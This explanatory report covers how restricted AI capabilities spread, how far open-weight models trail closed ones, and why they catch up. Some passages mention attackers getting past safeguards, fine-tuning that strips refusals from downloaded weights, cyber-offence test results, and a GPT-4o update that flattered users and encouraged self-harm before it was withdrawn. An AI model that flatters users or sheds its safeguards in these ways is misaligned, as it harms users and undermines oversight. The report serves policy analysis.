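# Anticipating and Shaping the Public Spread of Restricted AI Capabilities

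## What is a restricted AI capability, and how does it become public?

A restricted AI capability is something an AI system can do that only its developer or selected users know about or can use. Developers restrict capabilities to protect their business and for safety. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make the best models valuable also seem to make them dangerous in the wrong hands. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, or of an idea about AI, from those who first have it to other developers and then to the public.

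Most of these systems are large language models, programs that answer requests in text or computer code. A developer builds one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over a long and expensive training run. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The weights of a closed model are private, so users can reach it only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are mostly closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reproduces a performance index on which closed models held the top four places on 1 September 2026 and open ones the next four.

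### Five things a developer can hold back

The bare fact that something is possible can be a secret. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a new, unpublished theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found it. The company showed drafts to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, then published on 30 November, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Until that evening, everyone outside a small circle had been guessing what the attack was. It has no practical consequences for today's security systems.

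The method is how a developer got its result. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists technical papers, training code and configuration settings among the components that help others replicate a system, and gives competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse as reasons for withholding them. Even developers who release their weights tend to keep the method private. Mozilla counted sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its definition of open-source AI.

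A model's weights are a file, though a huge one. Developing the leading closed models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts. The report gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a model that outsiders could query but not download. Developers can separately restrict who may use a running model. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities.

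People also need the skill to use a capability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observe that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They therefore expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that well-designed interfaces let people with no technical background, including malicious people, complete technical tasks.

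A developer can release one of these and keep the others. When Anthropic published its lattice papers, the fact and the mathematics became public in an evening, but Anthropic kept the models that had found the attack, so the public could not use them to look for another. With a typical open-weight model, the public has the weights but only the developer has the recipe.

### From secret research to a public service

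At the most closed level Solaiman describes, secret research, only a select group inside the developer knows that a system exists, even after training has finished. At the next level, the developer uses the model internally and may announce it, perhaps with a few flattering samples, but nobody outside can use it. Her examples are Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, and Google's image generator Imagen. Under vetted access, the developer chooses who can use the model. A hosted public service is open to anyone who signs up, through either a chat application or an API (an interface by which other software sends requests to the model), but the model still runs on machines that the developer controls.

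A capability can also be restricted inside a product that is open to everybody, through safeguards that stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse these requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. The model still has the capability but refuses to use it for most people most of the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have made safeguards more robust, but attackers still get past them at a high rate.

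Vetting is also imperfect. An approved user can share a screen, lend a password or pass files to a colleague. Solaiman doubts that a developer can fully monitor any of this, but she still thinks the barrier is worth having.

Under all of these arrangements, the developer can later change or withdraw access. The governance researcher Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for offering a capability through a controlled interface, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as the power to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. OpenAI used that power in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of its model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with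 the release of an open-weight model, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

### Four degrees of public

A capability can be public to four degrees. In the first and weakest, people know that it exists. They can prepare for it, worry about it or try to copy it, but they cannot use it. In the second, a rival company reproduces it. The first developer then no longer decides alone who gets the capability, because the rival has its own customers and rules. In the third, a model with the capability can be downloaded, and in the fourth, such a model can run on ordinary hardware.

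One release can cover two of these degrees at once. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks (standard performance tests).

The gap between the third degree and the fourth is easy to underestimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026. But most people who have a copy of Kimi K3, an earlier model in that series, cannot run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla lists for serving it calls for 64 or more specialised AI chips. On the performance index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below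 the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025, the chips needed to run DeepSeek's V3 locally cost at least $256,000, not including servers and electricity. A small model that DeepSeek derived from R1 ran on a personal computer. It was weaker than R1, but that may not matter to someone with a particular task in mind, who only needs a substitute, meaning another system good enough to do what they wanted the restricted one to do. People can also rent time on someone else's machines, so a model too large to run at home can still reach a wide public through companies that host it.

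### How capabilities get out

A capability, or part of one, can travel by six routes.

- Independent rediscovery: another team works out the same thing for itself, sometimes helped by the bare knowledge that somebody has already done it.
- Publication: the holders print the result, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers.
- Staff moves: employees take what they know to a new employer, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts headhunting among the ways a firm gains a competitor's information, in a paper on dangerous knowledge taken up below.
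- Distillation: a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so that it comes to imitate the stronger one.
- Theft or leak: somebody steals the weights or passes them on without permission, as happened in 2022 when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version.
- Deliberate release: the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b.

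The routes spread different parts of a capability. Someone who steals a model's weights may learn nothing about how the model was trained. An engineer who changes jobs brings methods and skill but, if honest, no files. Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights, so a developer can lose exclusive control of a capability without a security breach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though this would not include thefts that nobody detected or that companies kept quiet.

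### Why nobody can recall open weights

The weights of an open-weight model usually come without the training data or code that produced them, although people often call such models "open source". The weights are enough to run the model, so every download is a complete working copy that the developer cannot take back. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models.

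Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down from the platforms, but it still circulates widely.

A determined user can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. They can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, usually through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

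Before release, a developer can still leave harmful material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists malicious fine-tuning about ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. The method is not dependable yet. Casper and colleagues mention a test on gpt-oss in which one version of this filtering did not work.

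Because release is permanent, it calls for care beforehand, but that doesn't rule out all releases. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

### Information hazards and framing

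Ordinary knowledge, like model weights, can do harm by spreading. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among its several forms is the data hazard, in which the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough for a suitably prepared person to work out the details alone, and sometimes it is enough to demonstrate that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can exist even when all the information is already published, because someone who wants to do harm must search among many possible means, and a public warning about the most potent one shortens that search.

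Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Something similar happened in the lattice affair, though it was the general public who noticed. The cryptographers who had reviewed Anthropic's drafts put up a web page for a "forthcoming statement", and the empty page added to the speculation, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. Bostrom only catalogued such harms, and expressly did not try to establish how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so citing his paper is not enough to justify silence.

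Framing concerns what people make of information once they have it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) proposed a common definition for communication research. Under this definition, framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what should be done about it.

His best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told subjects that a disease would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of subjects, but by only 22 percent when the experimenters described it as one in which 400 people would die. Entman cautioned that a frame is likely to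 have a common effect on much of an audience but not all of it, and that people with firm ideas of their own may not adopt it.

News outlets framed the lattice result in at least two ways, so a reader who saw only one of their headlines would have been either alarmed or reassured. WSOC-TV reported in its headline that Anthropic had found a way to crack "encryption that protects the internet". The Straits Times ran the headline *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, and another outlet reported on the same company statement.

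### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions about a capability: whether it will spread, whether anyone can foresee its spread, and whether anyone can influence how the public interprets it. Success with one does not guarantee success with the others. The second and third matter especially to the safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes, laboratory staff, officials and writers whose main concern is preventing serious harm from AI.

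In the lattice case, there was little doubt that the capability would spread, because Anthropic chose to publish. Outsiders foresaw that something was coming but got its content badly wrong. In *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, the journalist Metz recounts that Elon Musk wrote he had heard of a laboratory cracking 2048-bit RSA, the much more widely used method that protects bank accounts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written on the Friday before publication that the breakthrough posed no imminent danger to any system in use, but the rumours still circulated through that long weekend.

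Forecasts also depend on what "public" means. A prediction that a capability will be public within a year may prove right about a downloadable model and wrong about one that runs on a laptop. People who hope to influence how the public understands a capability have reason to start before it arrives, even though that is when they know least about what it will turn out to be. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, observed that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility with the audience or not being understood.

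## How long do restricted AI capabilities stay ahead of public ones?

Most estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. The estimates vary partly because researchers used different tests, and partly because they disagree about what counts as catching up and when to start measuring.

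### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's lag on a given test is the number of days between the first day a closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Raschka did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

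The lag of the best open model therefore grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better one, and then it drops. A figure taken on release day will be lower than an average over the whole year. Release-day figures also vary from model to model. Raschka's were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

Each of these figures measures how long ago closed models first reached a level that open models have just matched, so none of them shows how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. If some abilities are especially hard to copy, they will be missing from the average until somebody copies them.

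### Why Epoch AI's answer is four months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had lagged by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months.

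This is only weak evidence that the gap widened. The earlier figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also calculated that figure by averaging over levels of performance, whereas the 2026 figure is an average over days.

The 2026 estimate of a four-month lag also looks inconsistent with itself. Over the same five months, the best closed model led the best open one by an average of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI has estimated that the frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year, so gaining 8 points would take six to seven months. It also compared the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

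The measured lag is shorter than the 8-point gap suggests because of how Epoch AI defines catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time and compares the two models. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if its official score is lower. The 8-point figure comes from subtracting one score from the other, with no allowance for uncertainty. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, which is close to what 8 points should take.

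The 2025 analysis made a similar allowance, which could reduce a measured lag to zero. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading closed model, although their scores were 128 and 130. Raschka counted a lag of 71 days for the same Llama model, starting from the release of GPT-4o, an older closed model.

Four months is the better figure for planning defences, because it is roughly the earliest that an open model could plausibly have caught up with a closed one. Six months is probably better for deciding whether to replace a closed model with an open one.

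The number of months that a given point gap represents also changes over time. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic gained those 8 points in about ten weeks. An open model that stayed 8 points behind through the autumn of 2026 would have been fewer months behind than one 8 points behind in spring.

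Extrapolating from a single index is risky too. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the main Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, which weakened the forecast. Raschka's count of 93 days, on a related index, is also for 3 December.

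### The lag in hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures cyber abilities separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

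The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. A person with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

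AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Nobody was defending the network, so even a complete success would be little evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded company.

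Measuring the lag in months leaves out price, and the open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though V4 Pro didn't get as far.

Other estimates of the gap in cyber capabilities are similar. The security research firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found the open ones about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, by then the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was 6–7 months behind. The gap may have narrowed in early 2026 and widened again by autumn, but the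 tests differ too much to be confident of that.

AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. An early indication came in July, when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a second test, built on 41 known software flaws, the leading closed models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The two institutes gave no lag in months, and they couldn't have measured one for that outcome because no open model they tested had achieved it.

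### One model, two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On AISI's short tasks, it was five months behind closed models. On AISI's simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't the best at hacking even then. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5.

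CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 93%.

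CAISI fitted this to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, then compared the best American models with the best Chinese ones. The eight-month gap it found is therefore between two countries' models rather than between restricted and public ones, though V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was also open.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

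A 2026 analysis found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open models do this more, and lists it as a reason its own estimate of four months may be too short. Private tests can overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals.

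A test can also be too easy to show any gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On another set, GLM-5.2 beat the closed Claude Opus 4.8 by two points. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. If an index gives much weight to tests on which every good model scores near 100%, open models will look closer to closed ones than they are.

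The lag also differs by skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model six months older, but in cyber it was similar to one only four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A general figure is therefore a poor guide to the lag for a specific dangerous capability.

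Comparisons across years are also difficult because benchmarks go out of date. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that it is a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set. A test that separated the models of 2023 may be useless in 2026, but changing the tests makes the scores hard to compare. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading closed model scored 65 points on the main Artificial Analysis index and the leading open one 47. Part of that gap came from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method. The article also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but it gives no calculation, so that figure deserves little weight beside the measured ones.

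### Models that outsiders can't test

These estimates generally count the lag from a closed model's release. For a restricted capability, the count ought to start when the developer first has it, so the full lag is the measured lag plus the time the model stayed inside the company.

That extra time can be substantial. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to the dates in Epoch AI's table of models. Counting from the release leaves out that period. The released version may have differed from the announced one, and OpenAI must have had something like it before December. One case can't establish that four months in-house is typical, but if it were, Epoch AI's four-month lag would double.

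These estimates leave out some restricted systems. Epoch AI's table also lists the AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind disclosed in May 2026, as unreleased and without a score. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public benchmark results, and it acknowledges that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. It therefore expects its estimate to be too low. Raschka's figure of 93 days covers only publicly available models, so it excludes the unreleased Claude models that found the attack on lattice cryptography. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

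Government testers occasionally get access to a restricted model, which lets them measure a gap that public comparisons miss. On CAISI's test built from known software flaws, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21, and GPT-5.5, the best publicly available closed model in CAISI's table, scored 41. Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57. GLM-5.2 was therefore nearly twice as far behind Mythos Preview as it was behind GPT-5.5. This doesn't hold for every skill, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's other cyber benchmark. CAISI also tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would have got less out of GPT-5.5 than its score suggests.

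Developers of open models also delay releasing them. The analyst firm RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing, and that the reasons have shifted from safety checks to business, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Comparisons of what companies can build should account for this delay, but estimates of when the public gets a capability should use the date the weights are published.

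### From two years to a few months

GPT-3 stayed ahead for much longer. OpenAI described the model on 28 May 2020. According to Epoch AI's table, Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size with downloadable weights, on 2 May 2022, just over 23 months later. Meta did not allow commercial use. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience and Hugging Face, followed in July, 25 months after GPT-3. The table has no scores for any of the three, so these dates show when people could download a model as large as GPT-3, but not necessarily one as good.

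GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up about 14 months later, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. Most lags measured since then have been well under a year, with no clear trend.

Capabilities take longer to reach ordinary hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. A capability might then be downloadable after about five months and usable at home some months later, by which time frontier models will have improved.

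For many purposes, a public model can substitute for the best closed model without matching it. RedMonk argues that the test is whether a model is good enough for practical work, and treats the leading closed models of November 2025 as a reasonable threshold. According to @IT, RedMonk judges that open-weight models reached that threshold by April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. For anyone who needed only the November 2025 level, the lag was then over, however much closed models had improved since.

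## What speeds the spread of a capability, and what slows it?

Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so poorer developers can later afford what only the richest can afford now. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model based on this fact in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In one of their examples, training an image recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

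The cost falls because chips perform more calculations per dollar and because better methods need fewer calculations for the same result. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the performance p of its model is

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h turns dollars into calculations and f_a turns calculations into performance, and both improve with time. Reaching a fixed level of performance therefore takes less money each year, which brings existing capabilities to more developers. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed sum also buys a better model each year, which brings new capabilities to whoever spends the most. They call this the performance effect.

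Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want a model with some "Capability X". The large investor gets it first, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the large investor has something better. If X is dangerous, it will tend to appear first in a few large companies that a government can watch, and later in many places that it can't. Pilz and colleagues also warn that without rigorous testing, even the first developer may not discover some dangerous abilities until after a model is widely available.

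Followers can catch up completely when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have brought little improvement since.

### How long a smaller developer takes to catch up

Suppose a leader trains a model with a certain amount of computing power, usually called compute, and a follower has one thirtieth as much. If methods improve so that the same result takes g times less compute each year, then after t years it takes 1/g^t of the original amount. The follower can afford that when g^t = 30, so

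t = ln 30 / ln g.

The follower catches up after 3.1 years if g is 3, 1.9 years if g is 6, and 1.2 years if g is 16. A follower with a thousandth of the leader's compute would take 6.3, 3.9 and 2.5 years, respectively.

If the follower's compute doubles every year instead of staying fixed, the 3.1 years become 1.9. A leader that spends more can pull further ahead with new capabilities, but its later spending doesn't change when the follower reaches the old one.

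### How fast methods improve

The answer depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others. It covers 2012 to 2023 and applies only to pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They scored models on a scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

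C = k ln F + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6.

The weak point is k, because estimating it requires a family of models that share the same recipe but differ in compute, and Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta. The Llama 2 family gave a yearly gain of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gave 20. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range was 1 to 50. The follower in the example would catch up in ten months with a yearly gain of 50, but never with a gain of 1.

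A more direct method gave higher numbers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is by a member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several levels of performance, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The median across levels was 16× per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60×. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

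Each of those lines rests on a handful of models. Epoch AI reviewed the literature in a newsletter and noted that this method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000 a year. Its own best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Estimates that agree may also be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three estimates near 3, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

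| Yearly gain g | Source | Wait with 1/30 of the leader's compute | Wait with 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2024 paper, pre-training only | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

The formula also treats an improvement as equally useful to everybody, which may be wrong. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design on a small training run and 26 times less on a run thirty times as large. If many improvements work like this, a follower with little compute gains less from them than the leader does and waits longer than the table suggests.

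### Why followers arrive within months

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, a much shorter lag than most of the waits in the table. A developer with a thirtieth of the leader's compute could catch up in four months only if g were 27,000.

Part of the discrepancy is the time a model spends inside the company before release, which most measured lags leave out. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek-V2 matched it 14 months after that release, so the lag from the end of GPT-4's training was about 21 months, minus however long DeepSeek held its own model before releasing it.

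The leading followers also have much more than a thirtieth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. A tenfold gap closes in 1.3 years if g is 6 and in ten months if g is 16. The remaining difference must come from what followers learn or take from the leader.

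Followers can learn a lot from published methods, and sometimes just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI calls the second a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke four minutes once one had shown it was possible. Its main example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a program that came fairly close, scoring about 80 on one measure of accuracy compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. They trained it for four weeks on 64 chips. But they already knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, so the case doesn't show how much it helped just to know that the problem could be solved.

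OpenAI's o1 is probably a better example. It was the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about how it built o1, but several other developers had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's newsletter mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

Cloutier and colleagues see a recurring pattern in which one company makes an advance and the others work out what it did and copy it. By their tests, open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the next era, in which models carry out long tasks on a computer. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but their three eras are a weak basis for a forecast.

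Copying leaders helps followers only so much. Epoch AI points out that even a developer who knew exactly what to do would need a new training run lasting perhaps three months. MiniMax and Z.AI spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what the leader had learned. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish.

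The evidence that capabilities spread through hiring is weaker. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that because the leading developers had stopped publishing their efficiency improvements, these were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller rivals such as Mistral AI. But Epoch AI notes that they also move the other way, and that junior researchers earn around twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. One engineer with the right knowledge might save a follower months of failed experiments, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

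New companies can build competence quickly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese developers began building large models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open-weight models within about six months. They were catching up with models they could download and study, which is easier than catching up with a closed model.

### What distillation adds

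In distillation, a follower trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which is more direct than working from an idea. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Small models can learn only part of what a large one can do. On a hard science test, R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights) scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

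Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. If it cut the requirement to a quarter, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, and with g at 6 the follower would need six months, which is within the range of measured lags. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but MIRI's figure of 16 already reflects distillation, so applying the same correction to it would count its effect twice.

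The saving from distillation is largest for narrow skills, and benchmarks may overstate it, because distilled models can do better on them than in ordinary use. Distillation also doesn't replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need. More importantly for restricted capabilities, a follower can distil only a model that it can query. If a developer keeps a model for itself or for selected customers, outsiders have to catch up without distilling it, which may take longer than the average lag behind publicly available models suggests.

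### The accusations and the replies

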